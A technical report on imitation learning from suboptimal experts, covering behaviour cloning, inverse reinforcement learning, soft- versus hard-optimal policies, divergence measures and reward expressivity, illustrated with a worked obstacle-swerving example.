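# Empirical risk minimisation from expert demonstrations when no reward makes the expert optimal

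## Demonstrations, risks and divergences

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from recordings of an expert acting. The recordings are called demonstrations, and the expert is whoever or whatever produced them. Engineers use imitation learning when a task is easier to show than to specify, such as driving, which millions of people can do although nobody has a formula that scores it. ALVINN, one of the first such systems to use a neural network, steered a vehicle along roads in 1989. *Lecture 7* (Cevher, 2025) lists other applications, including helicopter aerobatics, urban navigation and object manipulation. A language model that learns to predict the next word fragment of human text is also imitating the people who wrote it, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025)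 treats this training as a special case of imitation learning.

In most methods, the designer fixes a set of candidates and chooses a loss that measures how poorly a candidate accounts for a demonstration. The computer then finds the candidate with the lowest average loss on the available demonstrations. This procedure, called empirical risk minimisation, can run whether or not the expert is any good. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) stress in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that their expert is an arbitrary policy, which need not be optimal. Real demonstrators are often suboptimal because they get tired and dither, and a data set may merge the habits of several people. There may then be no reward for which the recorded behaviour is optimal. In that case, how useful the lowest average loss is depends on how a finite sample relates to the expert's whole behaviour, so a model of behaviour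 has to come first.

### States, actions and trajectories

The usual model is a finite-horizon Markov decision process. It has a horizon $T$ (the number of decisions), a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution $P_0$ for the first state, a transition law $P_t(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward $r_t(s,a)$ for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives a probability distribution over actions for every step and state.

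Running a policy once yields a trajectory $\tau=(s_1,a_1,\dots,s_T,a_T)$. Its probability is a product of the environment's draws and the policy's draws:

$$\mathbb P^{\pi}(\tau)=P_0(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}P_t(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t).$$

This distribution over whole sequences is called the trajectory law. The trajectory laws of two policies in the same environment differ only in the last product, so the environment's factors cancel in any ratio of their trajectory probabilities.

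The occupancy measure $\mu^\pi_t(s,a)$ is a coarser object. It is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$, and it carries no information about which choices occur together in one run. For expected reward that loss is harmless, because the expected total is just a weighted sum:

$$\langle r,\mu^\pi\rangle=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi_t(s,a)\,r_t(s,a).$$

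Much of the theory considers only rewards that are linear in features, $r_{t,\theta}(s,a)=\langle\theta,\phi_t(s,a)\rangle$. For a car, the feature vector $\phi_t$ might hold speed, distance from the lane's centre and harshness of braking, and the parameter $\theta$ holds the weight of each. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) allows the features to be hand-designed terms or the outputs of a pretrained network, and caps the length of $\theta$. Because the reward is linear, two policies with the same expected feature totals earn the same expected reward for every $\theta$ in the class, even if they otherwise differ.

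### Hard-optimal and soft-optimal policies

A hard-optimal policy for a reward maximises $\langle r,\mu^\pi\rangle$ alone. With finitely many states and actions, there is always a deterministic one. If two actions tie for best, any mixture of them is also optimal, and a tiny change in the reward can break the tie and move all the probability to one action.

A soft-optimal policy maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness,

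$$\langle r,\mu^\pi\rangle+\beta\,H(\pi),$$

where $\beta>0$ sets the weight of the bonus and $H$ is the entropy of the action choices. In terms of the occupancy measure,

$$H(\pi)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi_t(s,a)\log\pi_t(a\mid s).$$

The maximiser is unique, and a backward pass through the steps computes it. Start from $V_{T+1}=0$ and, for $t=T,\dots,1$, set

$$Q_t(s,a)=r_t(s,a)+\mathbb E\big[V_{t+1}(s')\mid s,a\big],\qquad V_t(s)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)/\beta}.$$

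The soft-optimal policy is then

$$\pi^*_t(a\mid s)=\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Here $Q_t(s,a)$ is the value of taking $a$ now and acting soft-optimally afterwards. $V_t(s)$ is a smoothed maximum of those values, which is at least the true maximum and exceeds it by at most $\beta$ times the logarithm of the number of actions. An action whose value is $\beta\log 2$ lower than another's is half as likely to be chosen, and every action has positive probability. For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum. The soft-optimal policy then still exists for any bounded reward, but a hard-optimal policy is guaranteed to exist only under extra conditions, such as a compact action set.

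The formula depends on reward and entropy weight only through their ratio, so doubling both leaves the policy unchanged. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore treats an expert whose randomness differs from the learner's model as an expert with a rescaled reward. Deterministic experts are the limit in which the ratio grows without bound. They fall outside that paper's framework because the learner relies on the entropy term to identify the reward.

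Researchers introduced the entropy bonus partly because people make mistakes. Under a hard-optimal model with a single best action, one mistake gives the whole demonstration probability zero. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the bonus lets the model treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes, so any set of demonstrations has positive probability even when no non-trivial reward makes all of them optimal.

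### Copying the policy or fitting a reward

Behaviour cloning fits a policy directly by supervised learning. It searches a policy class for the member that best predicts the action from the state in the recorded pairs. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), an experiment in a driving simulator, notes that this turns a hard control problem into ordinary regression, but that the regression minimises error on states the expert visited, and the learned policy's own small errors take it to other states once it drives for itself.

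Inverse reinforcement learning instead searches a reward class for the reward whose optimal policy best accounts for the demonstrations, then uses that policy. To find the optimal policy for a candidate reward, the learner has to solve the decision process, as in the backward pass above, so it needs the transition law or a simulator as well as the demonstrations. Cevher's comparison of methods lists access to the environment as a requirement of inverse reinforcement learning but not of cloning.

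When $\beta>0$, the two approaches are more similar than they look, because each reward has exactly one soft-optimal policy, so a reward class indirectly defines a policy class. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore use the same terms for both. They call a problem well-specified if some member of the class reproduces the expert's trajectory law exactly, and misspecified otherwise.

### The swerve example

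*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes a racing driver who steers round an obstacle, sometimes to the left and sometimes to the right. A cloned policy that can only produce a normal distribution of fixed width around one steering angle learns an angle between the two and drives into the obstacle.

The same trouble survives in a much smaller problem. Let there be one state and one decision ($T=1$), with actions $-1$ for left, $0$ for straight and $+1$ for right. The expert goes left half the time, right half the time, and never straight: $(\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12)$. The only feature is the action itself, so the candidate rewards are $\theta a$ with a single number $\theta$. A positive $\theta$ favours the right, a negative one the left. The soft-optimal policy is

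$$\pi_\theta(a)=\frac{e^{\theta a/\beta}}{e^{-\theta/\beta}+1+e^{\theta/\beta}}.$$

At $\theta=0$ each action has probability one third. At $\theta=\beta$ the probabilities of going left, straight and right are about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and at $\theta=10\beta$ the policy goes right 99.995% of the time. For every $\theta$ the square of the probability of going straight equals the product of the other two. For the expert the square is 0 and the product is $\tfrac14$, so no $\theta$ reproduces the expert's policy and the problem is misspecified.

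Such data need not come from one undecided person. Suppose driver A goes left with probability $q$ and right with probability $1-q$, driver B has the opposite preference, and each recorded trip comes from one of the two, picked by a fair coin. The chance of a left swerve in the pooled record is

$$\tfrac12\,q+\tfrac12\,(1-q)=\tfrac12,$$

whatever $q$ is. If the log omits the driver's name, any given sequence of $n$ swerves has probability $2^{-n}$, which is also its probability under a single driver who tosses a coin each time. No method can tell the two stories apart from these records. Yet with $q=1$ each driver alone is perfectly consistent, A being hard-optimal for $\theta=-1$ and B for $\theta=+1$.

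Such pooling happens in practice. In the navigation experiment of *ABC* (2022), a paper on an adversarial variant of cloning, one set of 1,000 trajectories ran from the bottom left corner of a square to the top left, and a similar set ran to the bottom right. Cloning did well on either set alone but failed to earn a meaningful reward on the two combined. Labels for the separate habits would help, but robot demonstrations typically lack them, so *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) uses synthetic tasks to get them.

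If each trip has a second obstacle, two consistent drivers produce only left-left and right-right, each half the time, whereas the coin-tosser produces all four combinations, each a quarter of the time. The split between left and right at each obstacle is the same in both cases, so the occupancy measures agree, but the trajectory laws differ. If the state at the second obstacle does not record the direction of the first swerve, no policy of the kind defined above can generate the pooled record, because such a policy depends only on the current state. Rohatgi and colleagues list this mismatch between an expert whose choices depend on history and a learner whose choices do not among the ordinary sources of misspecification.

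### Two measures of the distance between behaviours

To say how far a learned policy is from an expert it cannot match, one needs a distance between trajectory laws. Two are standard. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over finitely many outcomes, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the squared Hellinger distance are

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},\qquad D_{\mathrm H}^2(P,Q)=\sum_x\big(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\big)^2.$$

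Squared Hellinger distance and KL divergence are both zero exactly when $P=Q$. Squared Hellinger distance is symmetric and never exceeds 2 (some textbooks halve it). KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments, has no upper limit, and is never smaller than squared Hellinger distance. The comparisons below between the swerve expert and four possible learners use natural logarithms.

| Learner (left, straight, right) | KL, expert first | KL, learner first | Squared Hellinger |
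|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.405 | infinite | 0.367 |
| (1, 0, 0) | infinite | 0.693 | 0.586 |
| (0.999999, 0, 0.000001) | 6.215 | 0.693 | 0.584 |
| (0, 1, 0) | infinite | infinite | 2 |

On a finite set of outcomes, KL divergence is infinite exactly when the first distribution gives positive probability to an outcome that has zero probability under the second. A learner that always goes left gives zero probability to half of what the expert does, so the divergence with the expert first is infinite, even though this learner never hits the obstacle. Raising its chance of going right from zero to one in a million lowers the divergence to 6.2 and barely changes the Hellinger distance. The uniform learner hits the obstacle a third of the time but has the best score in the column for KL divergence with the expert first. Ke and colleagues explain more generally that KL divergence in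 this order heavily penalises a failure to cover what the expert does but has no explicit penalty for doing things the expert never does.

Imitation learning mostly uses the order with the expert first, because the expectation then runs over the expert's trajectories, and those are what the learner has. Since the environment cancels from the ratio of trajectory probabilities, the divergence between whole trajectory laws breaks up into a sum over steps:

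$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\mathbb P^{\pi^{\mathrm E}},\mathbb P^{\pi})=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb E^{\pi^{\mathrm E}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{\mathrm E}_t(\cdot\mid s_t),\pi_t(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big],$$

with $\pi^{\mathrm E}$ for the expert's policy. Every state in this sum is one the expert reaches. A soft-optimal learner with finitely many actions and a bounded reward always keeps the sum finite, since it rules nothing out.

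### From the sample to the whole behaviour

Let $\tau^1,\dots,\tau^n$ be independent trajectories from the expert, and let $z$ stand for a candidate, either a policy or a reward. Given a loss $\ell(z;\tau)$, the empirical risk and the population risk are

$$\hat L(z)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(z;\tau^i),\qquad L(z)=\mathbb E^{\pi^{\mathrm E}}\big[\ell(z;\tau)\big].$$

The empirical risk $\hat L(z)$ is the average loss of a candidate $z$ on the demonstrations, and the risk $L(z)$ is its expected loss on a fresh trajectory from the same expert. Empirical risk minimisation returns a candidate $\hat z$ with the lowest $\hat L$. The excess risk of $\hat z$ is $L(\hat z)-\inf_z L(z)$, where the infimum is over the class of candidates.

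Cloning usually uses the logarithmic loss, $\ell(\pi;\tau)=-\sum_t\log\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)$. Its population risk equals the KL divergence from expert to learner plus the expert's entropy. The entropy is the same for every candidate policy, so if it is finite, minimising population risk means minimising the KL divergence. Inverse reinforcement learning often uses the suboptimality loss, which is the amount by which the best policy's return exceeds the expert's under the candidate reward.

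The empirical risk is an unbiased estimate of the population risk for a candidate fixed in advance, but not for $\hat z$, because the learner picked $\hat z$ for doing well on this particular sample. In the swerve example, if six of ten trips go right and four go left, the best fit under logarithmic loss is $\hat\theta\approx0.305\beta$. Its empirical risk is 1.068, but its population risk is 1.129. The lowest population risk for any $\theta$ is $\log 3\approx1.099$, at $\theta=0$.

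The sum in $\hat L$ runs over trajectories because these are the independent draws. Steps within a trajectory are not independent, since each state depends on the one before. Suppose a camera records every swerve as 100 frames, and the car is committed to one side after the first. Ten trips then give 1,000 state-action pairs but only ten independent observations of how often the driver goes left, so the standard error of that frequency is about 0.16. Treating the frames as independent would wrongly give 0.016. Foster and colleagues show more generally that, in the worst case, dependence within a trajectory prevents the generalisation error from shrinking with length, even though longer trajectories appear to contain more information. Longer trajectories can help when they include new, unrelated decisions.

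How far the final policy ends up from the expert has three causes, which Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, separated for machine learning in general. Write $L^{\mathrm E}$ for the risk of the expert's own policy, $z^*$ for the member of the class with the lowest population risk, and $\tilde z$ for what the computer returns when it stops, perhaps short of the exact minimiser $\hat z$. Under logarithmic loss,

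$$L(\tilde z)-L^{\mathrm E}=\underbrace{L(z^*)-L^{\mathrm E}}_{\text{misspecification floor}}+\underbrace{L(\hat z)-L(z^*)}_{\text{estimation error}}+\underbrace{L(\tilde z)-L(\hat z)}_{\text{optimisation error}}.$$

The misspecification floor (approximation error, in Bottou and Bousquet's terms) is the divergence between the expert and the best member of the class. Neither more data nor a better algorithm can reduce it if the algorithm must return a member of the same class. Reducing it requires a richer class, which usually increases the estimation error for the same $n$. Excess risk here consists of estimation and optimisation error. Many authors outside imitation learning also include the floor, so comparing bounds from different papers requires checking which definition each one uses.

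In the swerve example the floor is $\log 3-\log 2\approx0.405$, and the ten trips add an estimation error of 0.031. If the optimiser starts at $\theta=0$ and stops early, at $0.2\beta$, the optimisation error is about $-0.017$. It is negative because the sample tilted to the right by chance, and stopping early fits less of that tilt.

*Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the third term on the empirical risk, as $\hat L(\tilde z)-\inf_z\hat L(z)$. This term cannot be negative, and the programmer can hope to monitor it. Here it is 0.0035. With this definition, the exact identity becomes an inequality in which the statistical term is twice the largest gap between $\hat L$ and $L$ anywhere in the class. That term can be very loose. With $\theta$ restricted to $[-\beta, \beta]$, it is 0.4 for these ten trips, while the actual estimation error is 0.031.

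Theorists often set the optimisation error to zero by assuming exact minimisation, which is harmless for a problem this small. The estimation error also vanishes as trips accumulate. The remaining error is the floor of 0.405, and the policy that attains it drives into the obstacle one time in three.

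## What it means for an expert to be optimal for no reward

The swerve example has a floor of 0.405 because no reward of the form $\theta a$ has the expert's policy as its soft-optimal policy. Saying that the expert is optimal for *no* reward is a much stronger claim. Changing either the definition of "optimal" or the set of allowed rewards can change whether that claim is true of the same driver.

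### Hard-optimality and rewards that tell policies apart

Under hard-optimality, with no restriction on the reward, every expert is optimal for some reward. If every action in every state earns 1, all policies earn $T$, so all of them are optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, call the constant reward a pathological case. Asking whether any reward makes an expert optimal is useful only if we exclude this reward and any other under which all policies earn the same.

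There are many of these. Choose any number $\psi_t(s)$ for each step and state, with $\psi_{T+1}=0$, and let

$$u_t(s,a)=\psi_t(s)-\mathbb E\big[\psi_{t+1}(s')\mid s,a\big].$$

At each step, the driver receives $\psi_t(s)$ for the current state and loses the expected value of $\psi_{t+1}$ at the next state. Over a whole trajectory these terms cancel in expectation, except for the value of $\psi$ at the initial state, which no policy can influence. The constant reward of 1 is the case $\psi_t=T-t+1$. Adding such a term to a reward is known as potential shaping. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that these are exactly the rewards under which no action is ever better than another, whatever the policy. This report calls them trivial. For brevity, the statements below assume that there are finitely many states and actions, and that each state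 can be reached at each step by some policy.

We can determine geometrically which experts are hard-optimal for a non-trivial reward. An occupancy measure must be non-negative and satisfy linear equations, which require the probability of being in a state at step $t+1$ to equal the probability flowing into it from step $t$. The achievable occupancy measures therefore form a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon, and expected reward is a linear function on it.

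Suppose the expert's occupancy measure $\mu^{\mathrm E}$ lies in the interior of this polytope, and some other policy, with occupancy measure $\mu$, earns less than the expert. Walk in a straight line from $\mu$ to $\mu^{\mathrm E}$ and continue a little further. Because $\mu^{\mathrm E}$ is an interior point, the end of the walk, $\mu^{\mathrm E}+\varepsilon(\mu^{\mathrm E}-\mu)$, is still achievable for a small $\varepsilon>0$. Its expected reward is

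$$\langle r,\mu^{\mathrm E}\rangle+\varepsilon\,\langle r,\mu^{\mathrm E}-\mu\rangle>\langle r,\mu^{\mathrm E}\rangle,$$

so the expert was not optimal. If an interior expert is optimal, then, no policy can earn less than it does. None can earn more either, so the reward is trivial.

The interior consists of the experts that take every action with positive probability in every state. A driver who wobbles slightly everywhere is therefore hard-optimal only for trivial rewards, however well they drive. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves a more general version for discounted infinite-horizon problems, which also covers the boundary of the polytope. Each state-action pair that the expert never visits adds a direction in which the reward can vary, because lowering the reward there does not reduce the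 expert's return. An expert is therefore hard-optimal for some non-trivial reward exactly when it leaves some available action unused. One such reward is $-1$ for that action and 0 for everything else.

In the swerve example, the polytope is a triangle whose corners are "always left", "always straight" and "always right". The expert $(\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12)$ is the midpoint of the edge between left and right. It is hard-optimal for any reward that assigns left and right the same value and straight no higher value. Among the rewards $\theta a$, only the trivial $\theta=0$ meets this condition. The nontrivial reward $|a|$, which is 1 for either swerve and 0 for driving into the obstacle, also meets it.

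But the reward $|a|$ makes the whole edge optimal, including a driver who always goes left and one who goes left nine times in ten. No reward can single out the even split under hard-optimality, because a linear function has a unique maximum only at a corner, and the corners are deterministic policies. If the driver goes straight even once in a thousand trips, the occupancy measure moves into the interior, and only constant rewards still make the driver optimal. Under $|a|$ this driver falls short of the maximum by only 0.001, so a learner that tests only whether the expert is optimal loses a lot of information. If no reward in the class makes the expert optimal, the objective that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study in their 2023 paper still selects one under which the expert is least suboptimal.

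Being hard-optimal for some reward doesn't make an expert good, either. A driver who always hits the obstacle is uniquely optimal for the reward $1-|a|$. Any deterministic expert is optimal for a reward that is 1 for the expert's action in each state and 0 for every other action.

### Soft-optimality and the reward β log π

With the entropy bonus, the requirement turns round. Take an expert that gives every action positive probability in every state, and define the reward as

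$$r_t(s,a)=\beta\log\pi^{\mathrm E}_t(a\mid s).$$

Now run the backward pass. At the last step $Q_T=r_T$, so

$$V_T(s)=\beta\log\sum_a e^{\log\pi^{\mathrm E}_T(a\mid s)}=\beta\log 1=0.$$

Since $V_T=0$, $Q_{T-1}$ equals $r_{T-1}$, and the same calculation gives $V_{T-1}=0$. Repeating this back to the first step gives $Q_t=r_t$ and $V_t=0$ at every step. The soft-optimal policy, $\exp((Q_t-V_t)/\beta)$, therefore equals $\pi^{\mathrm E}_t$. For example, a driver who goes left, straight and right with probabilities 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45 is soft-optimal at $\beta=1$ for the rewards $-0.80$, $-2.30$ and $-0.80$.

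Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call this reward myopic, because all future values are zero and the learner can choose each action on its immediate reward alone. They also prove the result for continuous states and actions, provided the logarithms of the expert's action densities are bounded. Cao and colleagues had earlier shown, for discounted problems with finitely many states and actions, that the rewards with a given soft-optimal policy are exactly the myopic reward plus any potential-shaping term. This is plausible because, with $n$ states and $k$ actions, a stationary reward has $nk$ entries while a policy has only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves one free number per state. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same description for square-integrable functions and uses least squares to select one reward from the set.

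In a finite problem, every expert whose choices depend only on the current step and state (a Markov expert) is optimal in at least one of two senses. If it leaves some action unused, it is hard-optimal for a non-trivial reward. If it uses every action, it is soft-optimal for a bounded reward. A claim that no reward makes such an expert optimal therefore refers to one particular notion of optimality or a restricted class of rewards.

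When no reward makes an expert optimal, the reason is usually that the reward class is too small. The driver with probabilities 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45 is not soft-optimal for any reward of the form $\theta a$, since that would require the square of the middle probability, 0.01, to equal the product of the other two, 0.2025. Adding $|a|$ as a second feature with weight $\kappa$ gives rewards $\theta a+\kappa|a|$, which fit the driver exactly at $\theta=0$ and $\kappa=\beta\log 4.5\approx1.50\beta$.

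### Experts that no bounded reward fits

An expert that never takes some available action cannot be soft-optimal for any bounded reward, because a soft-optimal policy gives every available action positive probability. In *Fast Rates*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour state the trajectory version of this result, that all soft-optimal trajectory laws in an environment give probability zero to the same events. The swerve expert never goes straight, so no bounded reward makes it soft-optimal, whatever features the learner has. The formula $\beta\log\pi^{\mathrm E}$ would assign going straight a reward of minus infinity, which amounts to deleting the action from the problem.

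This kind of failure can be very mild. With the rewards $\theta a+\kappa|a|$ and $\theta=0$, the soft-optimal policy goes straight with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+2e^{\kappa/\beta}},$$

which is 0.0034 at $\kappa=5\beta$ and about 0.00002 at $\kappa=10\beta$. The rest of the probability divides evenly between left and right. At $\kappa=5\beta$ the KL divergence from the expert is 0.0034. If the learner caps the length of its parameter vector at $5\beta$, that figure is the misspecification floor, less than a hundredth of the 0.405 that $\theta a$ alone leaves. Without a cap the divergence gets as close to zero as one likes, but no parameter attains zero.

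A finite record also cannot establish that an expert belongs to this group. Someone who goes straight on 5% of trips has a 60% chance of never doing so in ten trips. Even after 1,000 trips with no straight run, a true rate of 0.3% would be just about compatible with the record at the usual 5% level.

Shannon entropy in particular rules out zero probabilities. Its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, so moving a little probability to an action that has none always raises the objective. In the 2023 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare it with a penalty of half the squared length of the probability vector, whose slope stays finite. With two actions worth 0 and 2, the entropy bonus gives probabilities of 0.12 and 0.88, and the squared penalty gives 0 and 1. In the swerve problem with the reward $|a|$, the unique best policy under the squared penalty is exactly $(\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12)$.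 The same driver is therefore one of many optima for $|a|$ with no bonus, the only optimum with the squared penalty, and not optimal with entropy.

Experts who act on history are a harder case. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove under mild conditions that for any history-dependent policy some Markov policy has the same occupancy measure. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) cites two older versions of this result, from 1996 and 2012. The Markov policy's probability of taking an action in a state is the frequency of that state-action pair divided by the frequency of the state. The earlier log, which pools two consistent drivers on a road with two obstacles, contains only left-left and right-right, half the time each. For that log, the formula gives a driver who tosses a coin at each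 obstacle.

Expected reward depends only on the occupancy measure, so the pooled log and the coin-tosser are hard-optimal for the same rewards, including $|a|$. But when the state does not record the first swerve, the pooled log is not soft-optimal for any reward that depends on the current state and action, because the soft-optimal policy is Markov and no Markov policy generates the log. The coin-tosser is the closest Markov policy. Left-left and right-right each have probability 1/4 under the coin-tosser and 1/2 in the log, so the divergence is $\log 2\approx0.693$. No such reward can achieve a lower divergence, however many features it has. Laroche and colleagues point out that such a gap can matter to methods that learn from whole trajectories.

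Suppose a driver picks left, straight or right with probability one third each at the first obstacle, then repeats that action at the second. Every action has positive probability at both obstacles, so the occupancy measure is interior and the driver is hard-optimal only for trivial rewards. Because the second action always repeats the first, the driver is also not soft-optimal for any reward of the usual kind, even a trivial one. If the state records the first action, the driver becomes a Markov expert who leaves some actions unused and is hard-optimal for a reward that favours repetition.

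Hidden information can have the same effect, but does not always. Suppose a driver swerves away from sun glare that the log does not record. If the glare at one obstacle is independent of the glare at the next, the logged swerves are indistinguishable from a series of coin tosses, which is Markov behaviour. If the glare persists, the first swerve predicts the second, and the driver seems from the log to act on history.

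### Limits on what Markov rewards express

Researchers have separately studied whether a reward can express a given task at all. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer who wants to convey a task to a reward-maximising learner using only a Markov reward, one that depends on the latest step and not on earlier history. In the simplest version, the task is a set of acceptable deterministic policies, and a reward expresses it if all of them are optimal and every other policy is strictly worse.

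One of their counterexamples follows the pattern of the logical operation "exclusive or". There are two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are the two that use each action in exactly one state. On the road with two obstacles this is a sensible request: swerve once to each side, so that the car ends up in its original lane. Write $r_1$ and $r_2$ for the rewards at the two obstacles, L and R for the swerves, and $M$ for the highest achievable total. If left-right and right-left are both optimal, then

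$$2M=\big[r_1(L)+r_2(R)\big]+\big[r_1(R)+r_2(L)\big]=\big[r_1(L)+r_2(L)\big]+\big[r_1(R)+r_2(R)\big].$$

Neither bracket on the far right can exceed $M$, so both equal $M$. Left-left and right-right are then also optimal, so the task is inexpressible. Abel and colleagues note that their example stays inexpressible under any transition law or discount factor. Another of their tasks is to always move in the same direction on a grid, where any of the four directions is acceptable. No Markov reward makes these four policies strictly better than all others.

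They also checked whether such cases are rare. For each setting, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and used a linear program to decide whether a suitable reward existed for each set. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They caution that this trend may be specific to these small environments.

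A single deterministic expert is always optimal for some reward, such as one that rewards whatever the expert does. The result matters for experts who mix different behaviours. Someone who drives left-right on half of all trips and right-left on the other half is hard-optimal for a suitable reward, but left-left is optimal for that reward too. A learner that recovers the reward and then maximises it may end up two lanes away from the expert.

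Abel and colleagues supply counterexamples and a test for individual cases. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) goes further and derives necessary and sufficient conditions for three ways of ordering policies. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) starts from preferences over histories. If these satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of rational choice (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), then every history has a utility $u$. The reward for a step can be the amount by which that step raises $u$, so it may depend on everything that has happened so far. For a Markov reward, the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, that putting the same step $x$ in front of two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor $\gamma(x)$ between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step.

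The two-obstacle task violates the fifth axiom. After a left swerve the designer prefers right to left, and after a right swerve left to right. With a factor for each first swerve, the axiom demands

$$u(LR)-u(LL)=\gamma(L)\,[u(R)-u(L)],\qquad u(RR)-u(RL)=\gamma(R)\,[u(R)-u(L)].$$

The left-hand sides have opposite signs, but the right-hand sides cannot, because neither factor is negative. A reward that depends on the first swerve avoids this contradiction. Abel and colleagues still prefer to study Markov rewards, partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with length that a history-based reward may be impractical to learn.

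### A poor fit, a limited learner and a bad driver

An expert may be misspecified because of the reward class, even when the learner can physically do everything the expert does. For example, the swerve expert is misspecified under $\theta a$ because the reward class lacks a necessary feature. The car can turn both ways, and a table of three probabilities would reproduce the behaviour exactly.

In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use "misspecification" differently. They assume that the true reward belongs to the reward class but the learner's policy class lacks the expert's policy. For example, a self-driving car may be unable to recognise the hand gestures that a human driver responds to, and a humanoid robot does not have a human body. Suppose a driver always goes left, which is hard-optimal for $\theta=-1$, and the learner's steering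 no longer turns left. The reward class is adequate, so adding features to it will not help. When $\beta>0$ and the learner can execute any policy, the distinction is less sharp, because each reward class defines a policy class. The choice of class still matters. In *Fast Rates*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour suggest inverse reinforcement learning, if computation is not a concern, when a few reward features capture the expert but the policy is hard to write down directly. They suggest cloning when a simple policy class contains the expert and no reward in the reward class induces the expert's policy.

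A driver can also be bad by a standard that everyone knows. If $|a|$ is the true reward, a driver's score is the probability of avoiding the obstacle. Four drivers show that this score has little to do with whether a driver fits a reward class.

| Driver (left, straight, right) | Hard-optimal for a non-trivial reward | Soft-optimal for a bounded reward | Soft-optimal for some θa | Score under \|a\| |
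|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0, 0.50) | yes, \|a\| | no | no | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | yes, 1 − \|a\| | no | no | 0 |
| (0.45, 0.10, 0.45) | no | yes | no | 0.90 |
| (0.09, 0.24, 0.67) | no | yes | yes, θ = β | 0.76 |

The driver with the perfect score fits none of the rewards $\theta a$. The only driver who fits one hits the obstacle on about a quarter of trips. For a learner with the class $\theta a$, learning from this second driver is a well-specified problem, and with enough data the learner could reproduce the collisions accurately.

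### Whether a richer reward class removes the problem

When the expert is Markov, misspecification of the reward class results from the designer's choice of class. The reward $\beta\log\pi^{\mathrm E}$ exists for every Markov expert with positive action probabilities, so a sufficiently rich class contains it and the floor disappears. If the expert never takes some action, large finite rewards can still match its policy as closely as one likes. If the expert acts on history or on persistent hidden information, the designer must also enlarge the state.

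The usual reply is that such a reward only restates the policy. You need to know the action probabilities to write it down, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that searching over rewards of this form is the same optimisation problem as cloning over the corresponding policies. Bowling and colleagues similarly object that if goals are defined as behaviour, the only computation left for an intelligent agent is to execute the policy or re-express it in another form.

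The backward pass that gave $V_t=0$ at every step never used the transition law, so the reward $\beta\log\pi^{\mathrm E}$ has $\pi^{\mathrm E}$ as its soft-optimal policy in every environment with the same states and actions. Suppose a driver avoids the left because a left swerve leads into a ditch. If the ditch is filled in, the soft-optimal policy for this reward still avoids the left exactly as often as before. A reward attached to landing in the ditch would lead to different behaviour once the ditch was gone. Cao and colleagues want a reward that can predict such changes. They cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules shift when the conditions they face change, so a model that only records the old rules cannot predict the new ones.

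An added feature need not be a mere restatement of the expert's behaviour, though the swerve example is too small to show this. With a single decision and three actions, the features $a$ and $|a|$ together can fit every policy that uses all three actions, so a perfect fit is no evidence of anything. With a hundred obstacles of different widths, the same two weights would have to fit a hundred different splits among the actions. Because they could easily fail to, a good fit would be some reason to believe that the driver cares about missing the obstacle.

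## The suboptimality loss without entropy, and inverse optimisation

If every reward in the class fails to make an expert optimal, a learner can still measure how badly each one fails. Without an entropy bonus ($\beta=0$), the simplest measure is the suboptimality loss, the expert's shortfall from the best policy. For rewards that are linear in features, its population risk is

$$L(\theta)=\max_{\pi}\,\langle r_\theta,\mu^{\pi}\rangle-\langle r_\theta,\mu^{\mathrm E}\rangle.$$

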